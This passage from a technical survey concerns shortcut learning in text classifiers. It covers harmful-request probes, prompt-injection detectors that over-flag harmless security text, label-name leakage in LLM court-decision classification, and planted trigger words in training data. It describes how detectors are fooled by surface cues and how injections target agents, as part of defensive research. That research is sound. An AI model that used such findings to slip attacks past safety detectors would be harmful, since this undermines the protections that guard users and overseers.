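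GPT-4o then rephrased the swapped requests without changing their harmless meaning, and the probes classified most of them correctly. This supports the idea that the probes had been relying on the frame. But they also labeled most of the unseen harmful requests harmless, so they may label most unfamiliar wording that way. A stricter test would also paraphrase the harmful requests and check that the probes still flagged them.

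The XSTest questions are harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of them as harmful. This is weaker evidence about individual words, because the questions may also share a sentence frame with harmful requests.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether a request was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on AdvBench, HarmBench and two harmless datasets. The probes had therefore missed a distinction that the models could make.

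### A new dataset changes more than the wording

Two collections of harmful requests can differ in topic, length, format and what their creators counted as harmful. In the test on unseen datasets, the harmless training examples were instructions from Alpaca, while one of the two harmful training sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consisted of questions. A probe might have learned to classify questions as harmful and instructions as harmless. It would then fail on AdvBench regardless of wording, because many AdvBench requests are instructions.

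A wider range of training data helps separate these effects. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, repeatedly trained probes on all but one, and tested them on the one left out. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was new.

Wang and colleagues used the same language model, and their probes caught 15% to 42% of AdvBench and 8% to 29% of HarmBench. Fomin's probes, trained on far more varied data, caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench. The set-ups differ in other details, but training on one narrow pair of datasets probably caused much of the Wang probes' failure on AdvBench.

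Many of Fomin's datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source was often enough to know the label. A classifier trained to identify the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time. But a 12.5-point accuracy gap remained among five datasets that contained both classes, so the single-class datasets cannot be the whole explanation.

Fomin then looked for activation features whose weights depended heavily on one dataset being in the training data, and found 14 among the 50 with the largest weights. Removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

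The weakness may also come partly from how the probe's activations are collected. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction to classify the request and took the activations after that instruction. This raised the average AUC on unseen datasets by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

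### Does a pretrained model keep its advantage?

A transformer might cope better with new wording than a linear model on word counts, because pretraining exposes it to many ways of saying the same thing. *Baszta* compares the two on familiar Polish texts and on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 Polish prompts derived from AdvBench. Most of the training texts are statements, while the new prompts are commands.

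| Model | Macro-F1, familiar | Macro-F1, new | Micro-F1, familiar | Micro-F1, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression + TF-IDF | 0.868 | 0.462 | 0.883 | 0.642 |
| HerBERT | 0.911 | 0.496 | 0.959 | 0.778 |

Both models lost almost half their macro-F1. HerBERT's lead shrank from 4.3 to 3.4 points in macro-F1 but grew from 7.6 to 13.6 points in micro-F1.

Neither change is good evidence about pretraining, because the new set is lopsided. It has 505 prompts labelled "crime", four labelled "vulgar" and almost no safe text. Those four prompts determine a fifth of the macro-F1. On a 333-prompt subset, giving every prompt the single label "crime" yields a micro-F1 of 0.910, well above what either model scored on the full set.

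The thresholds also matter more than the choice of model. HerBERT's macro-F1 of 0.496 comes from thresholds fitted to familiar data. Refitting the thresholds and rescaling the probabilities on part of the new set raised its macro-F1 on the rest to 0.699, a gain six times its lead over logistic regression. But with those settings it flagged every safe text as crime, making it unusable in practice.

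The refit helped because new wording can lower a classifier's scores while mostly preserving their order. In an earlier version of the Polish transformer, the average probability for texts about self-harm fell from 0.81 on familiar data to 0.27 on the new prompts, but the AUC on those prompts was still 0.94. For crime, the average fell from 0.83 to 0.19 and the AUC was only 0.72, so the order had also become less accurate.

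The classifier had also seen similar wording in training, because its developers had added 1,294 synthetic examples written as commands in the style of the new set. In a related configuration, leaving out all the synthetic data lowered macro-F1 on the new set by 16 points.

A better-controlled comparison comes from research on prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text meant to make a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its own. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) trained three detectors on the same 27,093 prompts and tested them on prompts from medicine, law, finance and computer code. Half of the test prompts were attacks written in the vocabulary of the field. The last two columns give the share of harmless prompts that each detector flagged.

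| Detector | F1, familiar | F1, new fields | False alarms, familiar | False alarms, security topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression + TF-IDF | 0.966 | 0.951 | 5.1% | 40.9% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 0.889 | 2.5% | 47.0% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 0.960 | 1.2% | 38.3% |

DeBERTa, a more recent relative of BERT, stayed slightly ahead of the linear model in the new fields. DistilBERT fell behind, mainly because it caught only 43.5% of the attacks in computer code, while the linear model caught 91.6%. DistilBERT had also lost nearly all its lead when Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers tested it on unseen news sources. A pretrained model can therefore keep its lead on unfamiliar data, but does not always do so.

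### Harmless text that contains trigger words

The last column of that table covers 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as system prompts, security and how attacks work. Shire and Kim took 872 of them from public collections and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. Two annotators judged whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was harmless, and they agreed on all but one. All three detectors flagged more than a third of the full set.

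A fixed list of attack phrases, used without any training, flagged 22.9% of these harmless prompts but caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test data. People who discuss prompt injection evidently use its standard phrases more often than many attackers do, so even phrases specific to the subject can be a poor guide to intent.

Shire and Kim tried every threshold, but for no detector did they find one that kept F1 on familiar data at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the 872 prompts from public collections. The lowest average flagging rate was 22.6%, for DeBERTa. In one training run, DeBERTa also gave 32.1% of the harmless security prompts a probability of at least 0.9 of being an attack.

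These results do not separate the effect of trigger words from the effect of topic, since a prompt about security differs from an ordinary one in many ways. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a more focused test, NotInject. The paper ranked words by frequency in harmless and in malicious text, picked those that ranked much higher in the malicious text, and used a language model to write harmless sentences containing them.

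*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 113 of these prompts, first with three trigger words in each prompt and then with those words removed. The table shows how often each detector raised a false alarm.

| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts | With trigger words | Trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
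| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The ordinary prompts come from different collections, so the fairer comparison is between the last two columns. Removing the trigger words eliminated more than half of ProtectAI's false alarms and most of Prompt Guard's. Lakera Guard still flagged almost half the prompts, so most of its errors must come from something else, perhaps the prompts' subject or phrasing. Deepset flagged nearly all the prompts in both versions.

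Some newer safety classifiers do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for its LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard's false-alarm rate rose from 0% with one trigger word to 3.5% with three, and Granite's rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. However, every prompt in NotInject is harmless, so a classifier that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. Shire and Kim found that two general safety classifiers had false-alarm rates of 15% and 18% on security topics, lower than those of their own detectors, but caught only 37% and 42% of the attacks on the main test.

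A detector can also raise false alarms when the suspicious text is absent. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that monitor an AI agent as it reads emails, files and web pages. In the usual test, the harmless examples come from other points in the same conversations. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on that test without using any words, only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts.

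They therefore compared each attack with the same point in the same task, changing only the injected text. Across six language models, the median probe flagged 80% of cases with no injection, 98% of cases with a harmless notice formatted like the attack, and 90% of cases with a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop.

Adding injection-free cases and harmless notices to the training data reduced these rates to 17%, 11% and 33%. In applications absent from training, the new probes also raised few false alarms, but they caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the original probes.

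## Do large language models depend on label words too?

Logistic regression and fine-tuned BERT learn from labelled examples that a label word predicts a class. A large language model can classify a text without such training. The user writes a prompt that describes the task, lists the class names and includes the text, and the model outputs one of the names. Researchers call this zero-shot classification when the prompt contains no worked examples.

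The prompt for Ovcharov's Dutch task lists two document types to choose from, "uitspraak" (a ruling) and "conclusie" (an advisory opinion). The advisory opinions contain the word "Conclusie" in a line of metadata. A trained classifier needs examples to learn that this word reveals the answer, but a prompted model can pick the label that appears in the text, even on the first document, because its prompt already lists the labels.

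### Matching a label name against a text

An early method of zero-shot classification used natural language inference, with the text as the premise and a template that turned each class name into a hypothesis, such as "I want to rate a book" for RateBook. The model chose the class whose hypothesis was most likely to follow from the text. In *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021) tested BERT models trained on three inference datasets. All three models assigned a voice-assistant request beginning "book a bakery" to RateBook instead of BookRestaurant. Ma and colleagues suspect the word "book" caused the error. However, the hypothesis for BookRestaurant, "I want to book a restaurant", also contains "book", so the shared word can't fully explain the error.

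They also shuffled the words of each text. On news articles with four possible topics, the accuracy of the three models rose by 0.3 to 2.7 points, and the models gave the same answer as before for 85% to 91% of the articles. The models evidently made little use of word order, much like a bag-of-words model.

A zero-shot classifier can also use a shortcut it learned in earlier training. One of the three models was trained on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Given the request "rate current essay a zero", it put the probability of "I want to rate a book" at 14%. When "one" replaced "zero", the probability rose to 63%. In FEVER, "zero" occurs in 407 pairs where the evidence refutes the claim and only 122 where the evidence supports it.

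A test of how well language models find information in long texts provides more direct evidence of matching. In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) hid one relevant sentence in a long text and asked questions that shared hardly any words with it. With 32,000 tokens of text, Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B was right 56.2% of the time, but 93.1% of the time when the question also listed possible answers that appeared in the text. A classification prompt also lists the possible answers. Such a list makes guessing easier too, so matching may not account for the whole gain.

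### When the name is not enough

A class name helps a prompted model only if it conveys what belongs in the class. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compares prompted and fine-tuned models at classifying attacks by type. Reports of bombings contain strong signals such as "bomb" and "detonated", and the prompted Gemini 3 Flash matched the fine-tuned models on this class, with an F1 score of 0.95. On the class "Unknown", three prompted models scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while two fine-tuned models scored 0.61 and 0.65. A model can learn how human coders used "Unknown" from labelled examples, but not from the name.

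Ovcharov found the same weakness in a task that involved classifying French court decisions by form. One of the six classes, "autre" (other), is a leftover category in the registry and covers 165 of the 787 decisions. None of the nine models classified more than 2.4% of these correctly. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) likewise attributes poor zero-shot results partly to codes with uninformative names and to labelling conventions that the prompt leaves out.

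The choice of label name can therefore change the score while the model and the texts stay the same. When Ma and colleagues changed a template for film reviews from "The movie is great/terrible" to "The movie is good/bad", one model's accuracy rose from 67.5% to 75.8%. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), which classifies Reddit users' responses to misinformation, more specific label names helped most on environmental topics.

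Li and Shan (2025), in *Semantics as a Shield*, found no dependable benefit from renaming the classes, which might be expected to stop a model from matching them against the text. They reanalysed old results on reviews that ended with an instruction to give the wrong label, but could not verify which models had produced those results.

### Masking the names in court decisions

Ovcharov provides the most thorough test of whether prompted models use label words. Nine models classified court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania, and the correct answers came from the registries' metadata. Each prompt listed the possible answers and included at most the first 6,000 characters of a decision. On six tasks, a keyword scan beat the majority baseline. It identified the type of French court 84% of the time, against a baseline of 33%.

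A successful scan proves that the answer is in the text, but a model may have reached the same answer in another way. Ovcharov therefore replaced the label names, including inflected forms such as the Polish "wyroku", with a placeholder and reran the same models on the documents. This removed an average of 6 to 10 words per document and lowered the scan's accuracy to roughly the majority baseline or below. The table shows the scan's accuracy and the change in the models' accuracy, in percentage points.

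| Task | Scan, names present | Scan, names masked | Median change, nine models | Largest loss | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, form of document | 96.5% | 51.2% | −15.6 | −47.5 | −0.1 |
| French, type of court | 83.9% | 33.2% | −1.1 | −6.7 | 0.0 |
| Polish, form of decision | 66.5% | 33.2% | −8.3 | −11.6 | −0.8 |
| Czech, form of decision | 56.3% | 45.8% | −15.5 | −26.0 | −4.2 |
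| Lithuanian, type of case | 48.8% | 25.1% | −14.8 | −27.2 | +0.9 |
| French, form of decision | 45.0% | 16.9% | −13.9 | −30.1 | −0.8 |

Across nine models and six tasks, accuracy fell significantly in 39 of 54 comparisons, after a correction for the number of tests. The largest loss was on the Dutch documents, where Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, barely better than guessing. Eight of the models lost between 7 and 21 points on average across the six tasks. The ninth, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, stayed within one point of its original accuracy on five tasks and lost 4.2 points on the sixth.

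On the Lithuanian task, the prompt offered the answers in English, such as "criminal", while the decisions were in Lithuanian. Some legal terms are similar in the two languages, but the median model's loss of 14.8 points suggests that models can match a label name by its meaning as well as its spelling.

### The same score by different routes

The scan found the name of the French court in most decisions, but masking the names lowered the median model's accuracy by only 1.1 points. The models could evidently recognise the court from the rest of the text. On the Dutch documents, however, masking significantly lowered the accuracy of six of the nine models, and two of them lost more than 40 points, close to the scan's loss of 45.

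Dependence on label names also varied across tasks for the same model. Llama 3.3 70B lost 22.9 points when classifying the form of French decisions but gained 1.2 when classifying the form of Polish ones. Llama 4 Maverick, a later model from the same company, lost 24.8 points on the Czech task and 0.5 on the Dutch one. Because dependence varies with both the model and the task, researchers have to test each pairing. A large loss in one pairing doesn't show that the model depends on label names in general, or that the task measures only the ability to find them.

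The Polish task shows that a model can score about the same as the scan without relying only on the class names. Its three equally common classes are orders, judgments, and judgments with written reasons. The scan was right 66.5% of the time and the models 67% to 74% of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, Ovcharov concluded from these scores that the models were doing little more than looking for the names. But after masking, the scan fell to 33.2%, about what guessing would give, while the models still scored between 57% and 71%.

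Ovcharov now attributes the models' modest scores to the difficulty of telling a judgment from a judgment with reasons. A classifier that recognises every order but cannot tell the two kinds of judgment apart will classify about two thirds of the decisions correctly, whether it recognises orders by their heading or their content.

### How leakage hides the better model

With the names included, all nine models scored at least 99.4% on the Dutch documents, so they seemed equally good. Without the names, their scores ranged from 52.3% to 99.9%. Removing the names widened the gap between the best and worst models on all six tasks. A label word helps a weak model more than a strong one because the strong model would classify most of those documents correctly without it.

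This can change which model comes first. Qwen3 235B was the best model on the form of French decisions, 2.3 points ahead of Sonnet 5, but with the names masked, Sonnet 5 led it by 8.8 points. On the Lithuanian task, Mistral Large 3 led with 98.6% to Sonnet 5's 94.8%, but masking put Sonnet 5 ahead by 7.1 points. Sonnet 5's lead over every other model was statistically significant on the masked versions of both tasks.

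A researcher who used the original ranking to choose a model for documents without such names would have picked the wrong one. That ranking may be more useful for next year's French decisions, which will still state their form. Sonnet 5's advantage is also limited to the masked tasks. No model was significantly better than all the others on the tasks where the scan had found nothing.

### What masking leaves in place

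Ovcharov masked the class names but deliberately left other tokens that reveal the label, including the name of the Procurator General's office, which identifies the Dutch advisory opinions. Ovcharov concludes that the models that did well on the masked Dutch documents were using this name. Sonnet 5's 99.9% on the masked documents is therefore not evidence that it understands the difference between a ruling and an opinion, since it may just have been better at using the name.

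Some of the measured losses come from the format of the answers rather than the missing label words. A trained classifier always outputs a class, but a prompted model writes text that a program must convert into one. Ovcharov's program read only the first line of each answer. When the names were missing from the Lithuanian decisions, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, wrote more than one line for 226 of the 997 decisions, up from 89, which explains part of its 18.7-point loss on that task. Format does not explain its 33.1-point loss on the Dutch documents, where nearly all its answers were still single words.

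An earlier release of the benchmark had a worse problem of this kind. Its scoring program marked Czech answers wrong if the model spelled them with the correct accents. This understated accuracy by up to 90 points and made one model look like a clear winner.

The test also has no random-mask control, so damage to the text may explain some of the smaller losses. Such damage is very unlikely to explain why one model lost 47.5 points on a task where another model lost 0.1 points on the same masked documents.

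A model might also recognise a published decision from its training data and remember what kind of document it was. To check for this, Ovcharov compared scores on unmasked decisions from 2025 onwards with scores on those up to 2023. All nine models scored lower on the recent decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. Sonnet 5 had the largest difference, but the two models that could not have seen any decision from 2025 were in the middle of the range. Memory is therefore an unlikely explanation for the scores, though this comparison does not rule it out.

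### Shortcuts in the examples of a prompt

Users often add a few labelled examples to a prompt, and the model can learn a pattern from them without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it gives the model a second way to acquire a shortcut, one that resembles ordinary training.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested this with GPT-2 and OPT, an early family of open models from Meta. Their prompts contained four examples. They added a trigger, either a neutral word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the examples of one class and to test texts of the other class. OPT-13B classified 96.0% of film reviews correctly without a trigger, 75.4% with the trigger word and 62.3% with the trigger sentence.

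The trigger did little harm when it appeared only in the examples, where it changed accuracy by at most 6.4 points, or only in the test texts, where the change was less than 4. The larger drop must therefore come from the association between the trigger and the class. One example was enough to create that association, and in prompts with eight examples, putting the trigger in one did more damage than putting it in four.

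Tang and colleagues also report that larger models were more susceptible, but their results only partly support this. Averaged over four datasets, the trigger word lowered accuracy by 19 points for OPT-13B and by 5 to 9 points for the three smaller OPT models. The trigger sentence, however, lowered accuracy by 30 to 33 points for all four models. The smaller GPT-2 model lost little accuracy to the trigger word because it was already performing close to chance, at about 50%.

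### Planted shortcuts in training data

Large language models can also be fine-tuned as classifiers. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and three Llama models on data with planted shortcuts. One shortcut was the word "honestly", which they inserted more often into reviews with higher ratings. They did the same with short comments labelled with one of four emotions, from neutral to excitement. One test set kept this pattern and another reversed it, so that "honestly" appeared in every one-star review and no five-star review. The table shows macro-F1.

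| Model | Reviews, same pattern | Reviews, reversed | Emotions, same pattern | Emotions, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.625 | 0.314 | 0.834 | 0.353 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.514 | 0.472 | 0.761 | 0.442 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.723 | 0.161 | 0.675 | 0.565 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.555 | 0.456 | 0.714 | 0.485 |

All four models did worse when the pattern was reversed. Zhou and colleagues tested seven kinds of shortcut in all, in 12 combinations of shortcut and dataset. The Llama models' performance dropped less than BERT's in 33 of 36 comparisons. But larger models were not always more robust. Llama 2 13B had the largest drop of all, on the reviews, where the smaller Llama 2 model's performance barely changed.

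A shortcut can also be a whole category of words. In another version of the reviews, an opening sentence gave the writer's location, more often a country when the rating was high and a city when it was low. The test reviews named only countries and cities absent from training. BERT's macro-F1 still fell from 0.652 to 0.318 when the pattern was reversed, so it must have used knowledge from pretraining to learn the general distinction between countries and cities. Llama 3 8B's score fell only from 0.689 to 0.671, although the model presumably encodes more geographic knowledge.

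### What has changed with newer models

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) supports the belief that larger models rely more on shortcuts. In one test, each hypothesis reused the words of its premise but did not follow from it. For example, "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" does not imply "The actor encouraged the lawyer". With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 was right on 75.3% of such pairs at 7 billion parameters, 48.5% at 13 billion and 3.6% at 70 billion. The largest version answered "entailment" almost every time.

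Asking that model to reason step by step raised its accuracy on these pairs to 66.2%. GPT-4, a stronger model, was right at least 99% of the time with or without such reasoning. But adding an irrelevant true statement such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, the drop was smaller, from 83.0% to 67.3%.

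On the court decisions, larger models did not consistently lose more from masking. Among the six models with published sizes, the smallest, Qwen3 32B, lost the most, 21 points on average, and the largest, Mistral Large 3 with 675 billion parameters, lost the least, 7 points. The losses of the models in between did not follow size, since Llama 3.3 70B lost 8 points and Qwen3 235B lost 17.

Models have improved unevenly on questions that share few words with the text they refer to. Modarressi and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-4.1 do better but still have trouble with long texts. Small open models remain weak. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B answered 30.6% of these questions correctly with 4,000 tokens of text and 4.0% with 32,000.

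Sonnet 5's results are the best evidence that a newer model can do without label words. Ovcharov turned off its extended reasoning, so its stability under masking does not depend on that. But a model that doesn't need a name may still rely on it when it is present. Masking cannot detect this, because it removes the name instead of making it wrong. A harder test would use texts that prominently name the wrong label, such as an appeal decision that names the lower court or a post by an ENFP about an INTJ husband.

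## How can one find the words that give the label away?

A researcher who wants to mask the label words, or swap in wrong ones, first needs a list of them. The quickest method is a text search, which takes minutes. The most thorough method uses language models to propose patterns and then tests each pattern on the classifier. Most of the quicker methods examine only the dataset, so they can show that a word predicts the label but not that a particular model uses it.

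### Searching for the label names

A keyword scan needs a list of every form a class name might take, including abbreviations, codes, plurals and other inflections. It also needs a rule for texts that name several classes, such as taking the first, and for texts that name none, such as choosing the most common class. If the scan is much more accurate than the majority baseline, as on six of Ovcharov's court tasks, the texts give away their labels.

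Many of a scan's errors come from how the program matches words. A search that ignores word boundaries produces false matches such as "KentJude" for ENTJ, while a search for whole words separated by spaces misses "INTJ," because of the comma. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) includes search rules written by a language model, and several have faults like these. One rule searches film reviews for "disappoint" as a whole word, so it misses "disappointed". Another is meant to find "favorite" together with a negation, but it accepts the letters "no" anywhere in the review, even inside "know", so it matches nearly every review that contains "favorite". This may be why the supposedly negative pattern predicts a positive review.

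Converting the text to lower case, stripping punctuation and reading a sample of the matches will catch most such faults. But even a perfect scan finds only the names on the list. A list of the 16 personality types would not include "7w6", and a list of Dutch document types would not include the Procurator General's office.

### Scoring every word

Association scores need no list, because they compare every word in the vocabulary with every class. A common choice is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

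PMI(word, class) = log [p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class))]

One can rank words by their pointwise mutual information with each class. This is the logarithm of the ratio between the class's share of texts containing the word and its share of all texts. It is zero when the word and the class are unrelated. A word that occurs only once gets the highest possible score for its class, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before they ranked the words in SNLI.

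Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a z-statistic that takes a word's frequency into account:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that fall in the class, and p₀ is the expected share if the word and the class are unrelated. The denominator is how much p̂ would typically vary by chance.

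Suppose a collection has 10,000 posts, half of them by INTJs, and each word counts at most once per post. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Word | Posts with the word | Of these, by INTJs | PMI | PMI after adding 100 | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTJ | 400 | 380 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 18.0 |
| because | 6,400 | 3,520 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 8.0 |
| zugzwang | 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 1.7 |

Plain PMI ranks the chess term "zugzwang" first based on only three posts. Adding 100 to the counts corrects the order, but a researcher still has to choose a cutoff. The z-statistic comes with one. Gardner and colleagues allowed a 1% chance of any false alarm among the 28,000 words in SNLI, which requires a z of about 5. By that standard, "INTJ" and "because" are associated with the class, but "zugzwang" is not.

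The test flagged many more words in SNLI than a PMI ranking would suggest. They included "for" and "to", which are slightly too common in neutral hypotheses, and "there" and "near", which are slightly too common in hypotheses that follow from the premise.

A word can have a high z and still matter little. With two equally common classes and a cutoff of 5, a word that occurs 100 times must fall in one class 75% of the time to be flagged, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5%, so large datasets produce long lists of flagged words. *CKBP v2* (2023) reports that 83 of the 3,852 words in its test set of plausible and implausible statements about everyday life were flagged, but describes them as too infrequent to do much harm.

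The test can, by contrast, miss rare label words. A word that occurs 20 times, always in the same class, has a z of only 4.5, which is below the cutoff. Repetition can also mislead the test, because Gardner and colleagues count each occurrence separately. That hardly matters in SNLI's short sentences, but on a forum, one member who repeats a favourite word could push it over the cutoff.

Neither score can detect a combination of words that predicts the label when the individual words do not, or distinguish a giveaway from legitimate evidence. Gardner and colleagues avoid the second problem by treating every single-word correlation as a flaw in a dataset meant to test language understanding, since a competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negative review. They accept that a system built only to sort film reviews can usefully exploit the word. For such a system, the availability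 test is a better guide to which flagged words to remove.

### Reading the weights of a linear model

Association scores rate each word separately, so "INTJ" and "Te" can both score highly even if "Te" adds nothing once the type name is known. Logistic regression learns its weights together, so it can give "Te" a small one. Sorting the vocabulary by weight takes one line of code. Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers did this and found the names of news outlets among their classifier's strongest features.

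A giveaway spread over several words can be hard to spot in the weights. If ten words always occur together and need a combined weight of 3, logistic regression with an L2 penalty gives each of them 0.3, and all ten may rank too low to be noticed. An L1 penalty may keep one and set the other nine to zero. Deleting the top words and retraining often brings up new ones, so it helps to repeat this several times. Even then, the list describes the linear model, and a neural network trained on the same texts may use other words.

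### Training on part of the input

Another approach is to withhold the part of the input that the task requires and train a classifier on the rest. If the classifier still does much better than the majority baseline, the remaining text contains clues to the label. The best-known example is the classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained on hypotheses without their premises.

In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) kept only the stop words in each text (common words such as "and", "of" and "the") and shuffled them. BERT, trained and tested on these shuffled words, classified 77.3% of Yelp reviews and 68.7% of IMDB film reviews correctly, where guessing would give 50%. With the full text, it reached 97.6% and 94.2%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, stop words gave 63.1% and the full text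 only 66.9%, so most of BERT's apparent reading ability there could have come from stop words.

Liusie and colleagues consider stop words irrelevant to the label, which is too strict for reviews. Their list includes "not", "no" and "too", which unhappy customers have good reason to use more often. Some of the 77.3% may therefore be legitimate.

Modern benchmarks for language models have similar weaknesses. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, trained logistic regression to predict the correct answers to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Its inputs were mostly counts of single words and word pairs, which cannot support the legal, spatial or causal reasoning that the benchmarks are supposed to test. Because the benchmarks offer different numbers of choices, they measured success with Cohen's kappa:

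κ = (accuracy − accuracy of guessing) / (1 − accuracy of guessing)

With two equally likely answers, an accuracy of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6. The classifier's kappa exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks and 0.6 on two of them, one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial relations. TF-IDF usually gave worse results than plain counts, since the words that gave the label away were often common ones. A search for such words should therefore try both.

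A high score on a partial input proves that clues exist but doesn't identify them, so the next step is to look at the classifier's weights. A low score is weaker evidence that there are none, because the clues may be in the withheld part or in a relation between the parts. In natural language inference, for example, a hypothesis that repeats many of the premise's words is more likely to follow from it, but a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't detect the repetition.

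### A word in the data and a word the model uses

All these methods find words that correlate with the label. A model relies on a word if changing that word, while keeping everything else that matters the same, would change the model's output. A model may not rely on a word that correlates with the label, and may rely on one that doesn't.

Liusie and colleagues show how a model can leave a correlation largely unused. They trained BERT on complete IMDB reviews and then tested it on only the shuffled stop words. It was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the BERT trained on stop words, so it had apparently learned only part of the correlation between stop words and labels. However, shuffled stop words look very different from the whole reviews it was trained on, so the test may not reveal how the model treats those words in a sentence.

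Gardner and colleagues ran a similar check by giving a trained model a single word as input. On SNLI, the model's confidence in a class was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that class than for the 50 with the lowest. On RTE, a much smaller inference dataset, the difference was 2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that these inputs are just as unnatural.

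A model can also use a word that a cautious statistical test would miss. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews and fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify them. In one version, an actor's name appeared in 0.1% of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 25, and 80% of those had the same label. This gives a z of 3, below a cutoff of 5. Yet putting the name in test reviews of the opposite class lowered accuracy by 4 points. When planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model got every such test review wrong.

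Some researchers test for reliance on shortcuts by comparing a model's accuracy on the examples a simple classifier gets right with its accuracy on the rest. Gururangan and colleagues did this for three inference models, using their hypothesis-only classifier to divide SNLI. The best model scored 93.4% on the examples that classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared 44 language models in the same way and found moderate evidence of a difference for those from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer. Such a gap is at most weak evidence of reliance, because the examples a simple classifier gets right may also be easier for a model that understands them.

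### Attribution methods

Attribution methods examine the trained model itself. They give each word in a text a score for its share in the model's prediction, and a researcher can then look for words that score highly in many texts. Four methods are common:

- The gradient method measures how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word. These responses form a list, and the length of that list, treated as a vector, is the word's score.
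- Gradient times input multiplies each response by the number it belongs to and adds up the products, so a word can count for or against the prediction.
- Integrated gradients averages the responses at many steps between a blank input and the real one, because a confident model may barely respond to small changes in the real text.
- LIME hides random sets of words, records how the output changes, and fits a linear model to the results.

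Methods that rank words by their importance to the model can contradict one another. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review in which the gradient method ranked "eastwood" highest of all the words and gradient times input ranked it lowest. Usually nobody knows which ranking is right, because nobody knows which words the model used.

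Bastings and colleagues, at Google Research, got around this by planting shortcuts. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a summary for a wider audience, describes one that used two invented words, "zeroa" and "onea". If a review contained both, their order determined its label, regardless of its content. Other reviews contained just one of the words and kept their original label, so neither word was informative alone. Bastings and colleagues also planted a simpler shortcut that used a single word, and another in which a word affected the label only if a second word was present.

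They added these examples to three datasets, making each 20% larger, and trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. On test texts that all contained a planted shortcut, these networks were right at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 50% when trained on the original data, so the planted words must have determined the predictions.

A good attribution method should therefore rank the planted words first. The table shows what share of the top-ranked words in short film reviews were planted. It counts the top word for the single-word shortcut and the top two words for the ordered pair.

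| Method | BERT, single word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
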